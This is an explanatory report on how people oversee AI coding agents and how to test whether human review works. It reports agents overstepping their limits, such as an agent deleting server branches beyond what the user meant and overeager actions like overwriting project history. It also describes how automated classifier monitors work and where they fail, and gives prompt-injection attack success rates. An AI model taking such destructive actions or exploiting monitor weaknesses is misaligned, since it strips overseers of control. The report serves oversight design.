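*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started a task. They wrote files of general instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, split large tasks into small ones and drafted plans with the agent. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study is therefore a good source for how people supervise agents, but not for how common each habit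 is.

An instruction influences what an agent tries to do but doesn't prevent anything by itself. In Claude Code, the software around the model enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt don't change them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's automated check treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, but that sentence can be lost when the system condenses the earlier parts of a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action for users who need a guarantee.

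Agreeing on the plan first prevents the agent from doing the wrong task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most kinds of session it cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan or ask the agent to revise it.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The figures are not a fair test of attention, because most commands are harmless and users often reject a plan just to ask for improvements. Still, a plan is short, arrives once and concerns what users want, which they know better than anyone, while a shell command may concern a technical detail they have never seen.

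Approving an agent's plan can fail to catch problems in two main ways. The plan may be too vague, such as "remove stale branches", so the product should make the agent name the systems it will change and anything it will delete. The agent may also depart from the plan. Several developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed the agent had followed the plan and reviewed the plan instead of the code. A product could help by showing where the finished work differs from the approved plan.

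In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but while a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. A user who meant to switch modes could easily approve it by accident. A team designing its own approval screen should give approval a key that has no other use.

### Approving each tool call

The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a specification for connecting language models to outside tools, such as databases, and it lets the model choose which tools to call. According to the current text, released on 28 July, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse those calls.

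In technical specifications, MUST in capitals conventionally marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The same page uses MUST for certain data fields in every request, so a product that omits them violates the specification. A product that calls tools with no person present can still conform, so a buyer cannot infer from a supplier's claim to support the protocol whether its product requires human approval.

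The recommendation also does not specify how the person gets the chance to deny a call. A prompt before every call clearly provides that chance, but a stop button does so only if the person can press it before the call takes effect. The protocol prescribes no particular interface, although the March version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. The sentence about the human in the loop dates from the first version, the Model Context Protocol (2024), when agents ran for much shorter periods, and it has survived partly because it requires so little.

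Approving each action can stop an error before it does harm, without anyone having to predict what might go wrong. But it depends entirely on the person reading the request to catch the error. In the branch case, the user would have had to notice that the command pointed to the server, perhaps after confirming thirty harmless commands in the same session.

### Approval fatigue in figures

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier engineering post, and 97% according to its figures from August 2026. Most of the commands needing approval are safe, so these rates alone do not show whether people still read the prompts.

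Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

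The low overall rate may be partly due to the setting. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so a developer guarding a company's customer database might do better. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so a replication by researchers without that interest would be valuable. Even so, 13.6% is far too low for a team to treat the prompts as a safeguard.

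A rough calculation shows how poor a bargain constant approval can be. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a user has to answer

1 / (0.001 × 0.136) ≈ 7,350 prompts

to stop one dangerous command, which takes about ten hours of clicking. At the 5% rate, it takes 20,000 prompts and nearly 28 hours. The frequency and the five seconds are invented, but the ratio between the two results depends only on the measured catch rates.

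Adding a second confirmation or a red border to every prompt would probably not help for long, because users would get used to that too. Showing fewer prompts should help more, if the remaining ones are about actions the user would want to know about. Anthropic's experiment did not test this design, so a team that adopts it needs to measure whether its users read the rarer prompts more carefully.

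### Standing permissions

A standing permission is a rule that settles an approval request in advance. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. A good rule removes a question that has only one sensible answer, such as whether the agent may run the project's tests.

Tired users write much broader rules than that. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts.

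A product can show approval prompts by default while many of its users have turned them off. A team that reports "human approval required" based on the default setting should check its own logs for rules that skip the prompts. It can also reduce the problem by offering a narrow rule first. After the third request to run the same test, for example, the product might offer to allow that test in that project. The "allow everything" option could go on a settings page instead of next to the prompt.

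Deny rules are more dependable because they work even when the user is tired, but a rule that blocks one form of a delete command may miss another form with the same effect. For the branches, it would be safer to give the agent a login that cannot delete anything on the server. OWASP's guidance on excessive agency similarly advises removing permissions before relying on approval.

### Restricted environments

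A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent can work freely but cannot reach other files, systems or the internet. It limits the damage the agent can do, whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and on the user's computer the operating system confines it, usually to the current project folder.

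In such a sandbox, the agent that was told to clean up old branches could have removed only local branches unless the user approved access to the server. A prompt at this boundary is also more informative than a prompt for every command, because it shows the user that the agent is trying to leave the sandbox.

The weakness of isolation is that agents often need to reach outside it to do useful work, such as downloading software, consulting documentation and sending finished code to colleagues. Each exception takes time to configure, and network access makes the isolation less complete. OpenAI complains about agents having to stop every few minutes to ask whether they may fetch a page from google.com. If a user responds by allowing all network access, little of the protection remains.

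*Running Codex safely* describes the network policy OpenAI applies when its own staff use Codex. The policy permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Other companies can copy this approach if they have somebody to maintain the list of destinations. An agent that handles insurance claims, for example, might be allowed to reach only the claims system and the postal address database.

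A sandbox also doesn't improve the quality of the work done inside it. An agent confined to one spreadsheet can still fill it with wrong figures.

### Automated review before a person sees the request

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a second model that reviews the agent's requests in place of the user. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and leaving aside some exceptions, an action passes through it as follows:

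1. The user's own rules settle any action they match.
2. Reading files and editing the current project go ahead without further checks.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges everything else, such as shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

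Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a dangerous command. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Designers of approval screens for people could similarly show the proposed action and the user's original request before any explanation written by the agent.

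In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. From these figures one can work out what both checks would have caught together:

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

Adding human approval of every command to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, while requiring people to answer a prompt for each command. This is the strongest argument in the data for automated review, but the testers were clicking through many requests, so it is weak evidence about a specialist who sees two a day.

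The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In the earlier tests in Anthropic's engineering post, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from actual sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, few enough that users would rarely notice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

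The same ambiguity led to the deleted branches. A person could resolve it at once if asked "Do you mean the ones on the server too?", which is a much better question than "Allow this command?". Automated review works best when it turns a suspicious command into a question about what the user wants.

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, but this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the tasks they gave the agent.

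A test of planted instructions shows more clearly how much depends on the model itself. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when those models ran without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

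Automated review creates a risk that users will stop expecting to be responsible. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own coding but switches back to manual approval when the agent comments on other teams' work.

### Interruption

Interruption lets the agent proceed until the person sees something wrong and stops it. It suits long tasks in which the agent gradually drifts from the goal, for example by rewriting a module nobody asked it to change. It is nearly useless against a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone has read it.

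Users move towards this pattern as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had changed the setting themselves. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

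Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but not all interruptions are oversight. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. People who complete 750 sessions are also unusually keen users who may have been more trusting from the start.

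The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. They gave the agents small tasks and checked the results, or reacted to crude signals such as an unusually long running time. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since a person can interrupt an agent without watching it continuously. The finding does mean a team shouldn't count a stop button as supervision. If nobody is watching the screen, the product has to alert the user, for example when the agent has run twice as long as planned or has started to change files outside the task.

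Users also need to be able to start over after stopping an agent. One developer found that giving better context to an agent that had gone wrong did not correct it, so he stopped it, rewrote his instruction and began again. This is practical only if the product shows what the agent has already changed and lets the user return to a clean starting point.

Agents can also interrupt themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These questions take little effort to answer and come while the answer can still change the work. But auto mode nudges the agent to continue without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. A team that turns on automated review to reduce permission prompts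 should check whether the agent has also stopped asking questions that users want.

### Undo and later review

Undo reduces the harm from errors the user misses. If the agent's edits are easy to reverse, the user can let it finish and judge the result as a whole. Claude Code allows edits inside the project without an approval prompt partly because developers can review them with version control, which stores earlier states of the code. Many products save such states automatically and call them checkpoints, but the word "snapshot" avoids confusion with checkpoints at which a person reviews something.

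A snapshot can restore only what it has stored, so version control cannot bring back changes the developer never saved to it. For this reason, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and passes the result to the classifier. Restoring files on one computer also does not recall an email, cancel a payment or bring back records in another company's system. A product should tell users what its undo button will and won't restore.

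Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 250 actions would contain two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to consider each approval request properly, which they couldn't do for all 250. However, the figure relies on Claude's classifications, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The share might be far higher for a customer service agent that sends emails all day.

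Designers can also lower the share of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. The agent can move files to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, save emails as drafts or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. The delay has to be long enough for somebody to notice the mistake, so an overnight run needs more than ten minutes.

Later review can use a digest, a summary of what the agent did that day or week. This spares the reviewer interruptions and can show patterns that no single request reveals, such as a growing number of attempts to reach blocked systems. But like sampling, a digest of finished actions is suitable only where the company can still correct errors.

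How much control a digest gives people depends largely on whether it arrives before or after the agent's actions take effect. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and return proposed code changes for engineers to review in the morning. None of the changes have entered the main product yet, so the engineers can still reject them. A morning email listing changes that were already live would look much the same but give them far less control.

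People reviewing an agent's finished work take shortcuts, which a digest can encourage or counteract. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who skimmed the agent's summary, accepted code because it passed its tests, or trusted the agent because they did not know the programming language. After every correction, the developer also had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. One untested way to improve the digest is to start with irreversible actions, blocked requests and departures from the plan, taken from the system's records instead of the agent's own account.

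### What would have saved the branches

For the deleted branches, the patterns differ a good deal in how much they would have helped.

| Pattern | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Agreeing the plan | Probably, if the plan named the server |
| Approving each action | Possibly, but testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands |
| Standing permissions | Yes, with a rule or login that forbids deletion on the server |
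| Restricted environment | Yes, unless the user had opened access to the server |
| Automated review | Probably. Anthropic says auto mode would block it, but vague consent is a known weakness |
| Interruption | Unlikely, because the deletion is too quick |
| Undo | It would have limited the damage, if a copy existed |
| Digest | No, but it might have prevented a repetition |

The most reliable measures here work even if nobody is paying attention during the task. However, the same restrictions would obstruct a user who does want to delete branches on the server. That user should be able to grant permission for one task after seeing a list of the affected branches. For an agent that merges customer records, the equivalent would be a login that can mark duplicates but not delete them, and a list of proposed deletions for the sales team to approve.

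### Default settings in current products

Defaults matter because many people never change them. One developer in the interviews said he used the standard mode and had not looked much into the configuration. The table compares the documented defaults of Claude Code, Anthropic's Agent SDK (a toolkit companies use to build their own agents) and Codex.

| | Claude Code, interactive session | Agent SDK | Codex, on the user's computer |
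|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | November 2026 | November 2026 | May 2026 |
| Runs without asking | Reading files, editing the project and whatever the classifier passes | Reading project files and other read-only commands | Work inside the sandbox |
| Who decides on the rest | The classifier | Rules or code that the developer has set up. Without them, the software refuses | The user |
| Internet | Read-only requests pass. The classifier blocks sensitive data from leaving | Only with prior approval | Off |
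| Main alternative | Manual approval | Auto mode | Automated review |

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data still start with manual approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user of the standard version has moved from a gate to something closer to a switch, with a software gate in between.

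According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user is still the default reviewer in Codex. Customers can instead use *Auto-review*, which sends eligible requests to a reviewing agent and keeps the sandbox in place. OpenAI turns this option on for its own staff, so the default it gives customers is more cautious than its own practice.

The products all let the agent read and edit within its own project, and put some check before actions that destroy data or reach outside it. Claude Code's classifier blocks mass deletion, releases to live systems and the irreversible destruction of existing files unless the user has clearly authorised them. OpenAI designed its automated review to stop actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. Both let the user intervene or return to manual approval. IMDA and OWASP recommend human approval for much the same actions, so a team whose agent asks for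 confirmation before irreversible steps and has a working stop control is following a widely shared practice.

Codex and Claude Code differ in how much the agent can do without asking. In Codex, the agent may act inside the sandbox but must ask before acting outside it. Users can predict when it will ask, but a harmless download needs approval just as a risky one does. Claude Code judges each action against the user's request. This leads to fewer unnecessary questions, but nobody can predict exactly which actions will run without approval.

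Claude Code and Codex differ in how they handle sending code to a project's main branch. Current versions of Claude Code generally do this without a prompt, although an earlier Anthropic post listed it among the blocked actions. In Codex, the agent would first have to ask for network access. A company that relies on either product for oversight should list the actions it wants a person to confirm, set them as explicit rules, and check them again after each update, because the defaults may change.

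## Testing whether the human check works, and when to change it

To find out whether a human check works, a company has to mix known errors into the reviewers' normal work, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct items they reject. Approval records alone can't show this. The company should also decide in advance which results will lead to more or less review. Most examples below use the insurer whose employees review letters that a language model drafts from claim files.

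### The rule, the mechanism and the evidence

Suppose the insurer's AI policy says that an employee reviews every letter. An article on Mondaq calls such a sentence a stated control. It distinguishes this from the operating control, which is the mechanism that carries out the rule, and from the evidence that the mechanism operated. Auditors have likewise long examined a control's design, implementation and operation separately.

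At the insurer, the mechanism includes software that holds each letter until someone approves it, a screen that shows the customer's insurance policy, enough time to compare the letter with the policy, and the freedom to reject the letter. If the software releases all waiting letters at six in the evening so that customers get an answer the same day, those letters go out without the approval that the insurer's rules require. The evidence would be a log of who approved each letter, what the screen displayed, and what happened to rejected letters.

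The article lists eight elements to trace for each control: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Timing needs particular care with agents, because a person who approves the goal at the start has not approved the data, tools and transactions that the agent chooses later.

A check can have all eight elements and still miss most errors, so the insurer also needs to test the check on letters where it already knows the right answer.

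### What rejection rates and review times conceal

Many companies already record the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. A KPMG India partner writing in Business Today advises companies to track how often reviewers intervene and whether they handle similar cases consistently. Both figures are easy to collect, but a low rate of intervention may mean either that the output is good or that reviewers are inattentive. Consistency is a little more informative, because if one employee approves a letter and another rejects it, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement proves less, since both may have missed the same error.

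Review time has a similar weakness. If comparing a letter with the policy takes four minutes and an employee approves it after eight seconds, there was no proper check. But a long review doesn't show that the employee checked the letter, because they may have been on the telephone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a company that measured only time and confidence would have overestimated the interface's benefit.

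*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide. Reviewers who approve more errors can have the same overall score as those who reject more sound work.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer runs a test with 2,000 letters and plants errors in 100 of them. For simplicity, assume that the other 1,900 are sound. The reviewers reject 60 of the faulty letters and 95 of the sound ones.

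This gives a **catch rate** of 60 / 100 = 60% for the faulty letters and a **false alarm rate** of 95 / 1,900 = 5% for the sound ones.

The overall rejection rate is (60 + 95) / 2,000 = 7.75%. Reviewers who rejected letters at random could have the same rate but would catch only about eight of the 100 errors.

Neither rate is enough alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, and one who approves everything never raises a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of **sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

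d′ = Z(catch rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 5% becomes about −1.64. For the insurer's reviewers,

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9

A d′ of 0 means reviewers can't tell faulty letters from sound ones, and higher values mean they separate them better. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the reviewer's judgements of the two kinds of letter follow bell curves of equal width. It also can't be calculated when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The usual correction, described in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces those rates with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors would then get a rate of 97.5%.

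Reviewers with the same sensitivity can draw the line between "approve" and "reject" in different places. This line is called the criterion. The table shows what would happen to the 2,000 letters if the insurer's reviewers moved it.

| How readily reviewers reject | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Letters rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly certain | 33% | 1% | 52 | 1.9 |
| As in the test | 60% | 5% | 155 | 1.9 |
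| On slight doubt | 81% | 15% | 366 | 1.9 |
| At random | 8% | 8% | 155 | 0 |

If the catch rate is too low but d′ is high, the insurer may only need to tell employees to reject when in doubt, though this will cause more false alarms. If d′ is low, that instruction mostly adds false alarms, and employees need better evidence on the screen, more time or more knowledge of the subject.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows why every report should include the false alarm rate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught about 99% of the errors. But as the assistant's account of its own checks became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. This share barely changed for the two most advanced models.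 A company that replaces human reviewers with a second model should therefore give that model the same test.

### How to plant errors

US regulators already require such tests in other fields. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiners know (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

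The insurer can copy correct letters, put one error into each copy and send the copies through the normal queue. The software must hold back these test letters even if a reviewer approves them, so that none reaches a customer. It is fair to tell employees that tests take place, without saying which letters are tests.

The errors should resemble those the system really makes, in proportion to how often it makes them, with extra cases of the most harmful kinds. People who invent errors tend to choose noticeable ones, which are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the altered rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. Overall, they caught 44%, with a false alarm rate of 10% (a d′ of about 1.1). The insurer should therefore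 report the catch rate separately for each kind of error, such as wrong amounts and missing deadlines.

The planted errors should also include omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on incorrect statements.

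The test should record the reviewer's final action. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a wrong AI rating but rarely revised their own. At the insurer, an employee who notices the wrong amount and still presses "send" has not caught the error. Reviewers should also mark what is wrong, because someone who rejects a letter for its tone has caught a wrong amount only by luck. Chen and colleagues checked this, and in 98% of the catches the model had named the requirement that the recommendation broke.

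One hundred planted errors give only a moderately precise estimate of the insurer's catch rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. With 20 planted errors and 12 catches, the interval would be about 39% to 78%, too wide to tell a poor check from a fairly good one. These intervals treat every letter as a separate trial, so the uncertainty is larger if one careless employee accounts for most of the misses.

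Someone should also examine the 95 "sound" letters that the reviewers rejected. In a real test, some of them will contain errors that nobody planted, and counting those rejections as false alarms would penalize reviewers for catching real errors.

To test how well a person supervises an agent, the company can stage dangerous actions in a copy of the real environment. The supervisor has to stop each action before it does harm, so the test must also measure how long stopping it takes. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. Response times alone would make this supervision look fast.

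The test should also cover cases that never reach a person. If automatic triggers send 70% of an agent's faulty actions to reviewers, and reviewers catch 60% of those, the company stops

0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

of them. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. At that ratio, the software that chooses the 50 matters far more than how carefully people read them.

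### Real errors are rarer and easier to miss

In the insurer's test, one letter in 20 was faulty. If the real figure is one in 200, reviewers will probably catch fewer than the 60% they caught in the test. People who search for something rare expect not to find it, and they miss it more often when it is there. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

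The main cause seems to be the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not change significantly. In the insurer's table, this would be a move from the second row to the first, where the catch rate is 33% even though the reviewers are just as able.

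The size of that drop is only an illustration. The pooled studies used images, not letters, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. The shift was also stronger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, and employees who review letters rarely find that out right away.

Planting errors to test reviewers can also make them more alert. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people classified images of blood cells on a commercial platform. Some were test images, which came with feedback. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other, ordinary images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images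 and raised more false alarms.

This can be useful, because a company may want its reviewers to be more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also found that adding known targets helped people find the real ones, but mainly those that resembled the known targets. If every planted error at the insurer is a wrong amount, employees may become more alert to wrong amounts but not to wrong appeal deadlines. The insurer also has to keep planting errors, or the measured catch rate will no longer describe the normal work.

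Planting errors at the real rate would avoid most of this distortion, but at one error per 200 letters, a test with 100 errors would require 20,000 letters. It is more practical to start with the concentrated test and treat its result as a likely upper limit. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors when errors are common, the check is weak and the slower test is unnecessary. After the concentrated test, the insurer can plant a few errors every week and have specialists re-examine a random sample of approved letters for real errors.

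### Is the check better than no check?

A catch rate does not show whether the company is better off with the reviewers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite for the losses from combining people and AI, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's generative products. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

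People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

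The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers pooled 420 newer papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from 171 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so errors they missed could have changed the estimates.

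Approval steps may still be useful despite these averages. Most of the experiments in the 2024 review gave people AI advice and let them decide, which differs from reviewing a finished letter. The measure of performance also matters. If the insurer sent all 2,000 letters unreviewed, 95% would be handled correctly. With review, this falls to 93.25%, because reviewers stop 60 of the 100 faulty letters but wrongly hold up 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. Accuracy treats a wrong promise of €5,000 and a day's delay as equally bad, so the insurer should compare the cost of the two kinds of mistake instead.

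*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this analysis was exploratory. The insurer could have employees decide whether the policy covers the damage while the model writes the letter, then check whether fewer wrong letters go out than when employees only approve drafts.

### How many clean cases justify less review

A team that wants to remove a check usually points to a run of cases without a serious error. Simple probability shows how much such a run proves. If each case has the same probability p of a serious error and the cases are independent, the probability of finding none in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

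(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about one time in 20, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean run of any other length, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
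| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single serious error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation holds only under certain conditions:

- **The cases are independent.** Three hundred steps in one long agent task, or 300 letters about the same storm, can all go wrong for the same reason and count for much less than 300.
- **The cases are representative.** A clean run of small claims says little about large ones, so the team should draw cases at random from the type whose review it wants to reduce.
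- **Someone checks them reliably.** If the insurer counts ordinary approvals by reviewers who catch 60% of errors, the limit is not 1% but about 1.7%. With reviewers like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, it is above 7%.

The count must also be based on the system's output before anyone corrects it. If specialists examine letters after reviewers have corrected them, a run of letters without errors shows that the system and its reviewers do well together. That doesn't justify removing the reviewers.

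Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do. Under the break-even rule for deciding what to check, the online shop's $600 refunds are worth reviewing unless the error rate is below about 0.42%, so the shop would need roughly 720 error-free refunds before it could stop reviewing them on cost grounds. It would need far fewer error-free replies to stop reviewing those with $40 at stake.

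The count starts again with a new model, tool or group of users, because the earlier cases came from a different system or kind of work. The Mondaq article also recommends re-evaluating a system when its model, data, purpose or level of autonomy changes. A product with 20 cases a week needs 15 weeks to reach 300, and developers replace their models so often that it may hardly ever finish a count. The team can shorten the wait by saving the inputs of earlier cases, running them through the new model in a test environment and having specialists check the results.

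### Rules for loosening and tightening

The team should write down these rules before it sees the results. Suppose the true rate of serious errors is 1% and a team restarts its count after every failure. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of being a clean run, so ten attempts have about a 40% chance of including at least one. A manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to report only the clean run.

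The insurer's rules might look like this, with invented figures.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| 300 clean small-claim letters, drawn at random and checked by specialists | Review one small-claim letter in five instead of all |
| 300 more clean letters from those sent without review | Review one in 20 |
| One serious error reaches a customer | Review every letter of that type again and look for the cause |
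| Catch rate below 50% in a test with 100 planted errors | Give each reviewer fewer letters, improve the screen and repeat the test |
| False alarm rate above 10% | Go through the rejected letters with the reviewers and clarify the instructions |
| New model, tool or group of customers | Review everything and restart the count |
| Letters wait longer than two days for review | Slow down the drafting, not the reading |

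The insurer requires hundreds of cases to loosen the review but only one to tighten it, because it learns more about the error rate from one serious error than from one clean letter, and because an unnecessary week of full review does little harm compared with a week of wrong promises. It also loosens the review one step at a time and always keeps checking a random sample.

The rule on low catch rates has a precedent in US airport screening. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners must attend remedial training if their monthly score on the projected weapons falls below a set standard.

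If reviewers miss too many errors, the insurer should limit what the system can do until they improve, for instance by letting it draft letters only for claims below €1,000. Sending reviewers more cases would not help, because employees who already skim 200 letters a day will catch even less with 300.

A second reviewer helps only with the right decision rule. If either of two reviewers can stop a letter, and each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch

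1 − 0.4² = 84%

and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to almost 10%. A majority vote can do the opposite. If each of three reviewers catches 40%, the majority catches only about 35%. Epping and colleagues saw this in an experiment with students. When cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, the average student missed 51% of them, and majorities of seven missed more. In practice, two reviewers also tend to overlook the same errors, so the real gain from adding one will be smaller than 84% suggests.

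### Harms too rare to sample

The 300-case rule uses too few cases to measure the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's databases destroys one in every 100,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the company would need 300,000 tasks without losing a database. At 1,000 tasks a month, that would take 25 years, which is longer than any model will stay in use. This agent would almost certainly complete 300 tasks without destroying a database, so a clean run of that length would be worthless as evidence about the most important risk.

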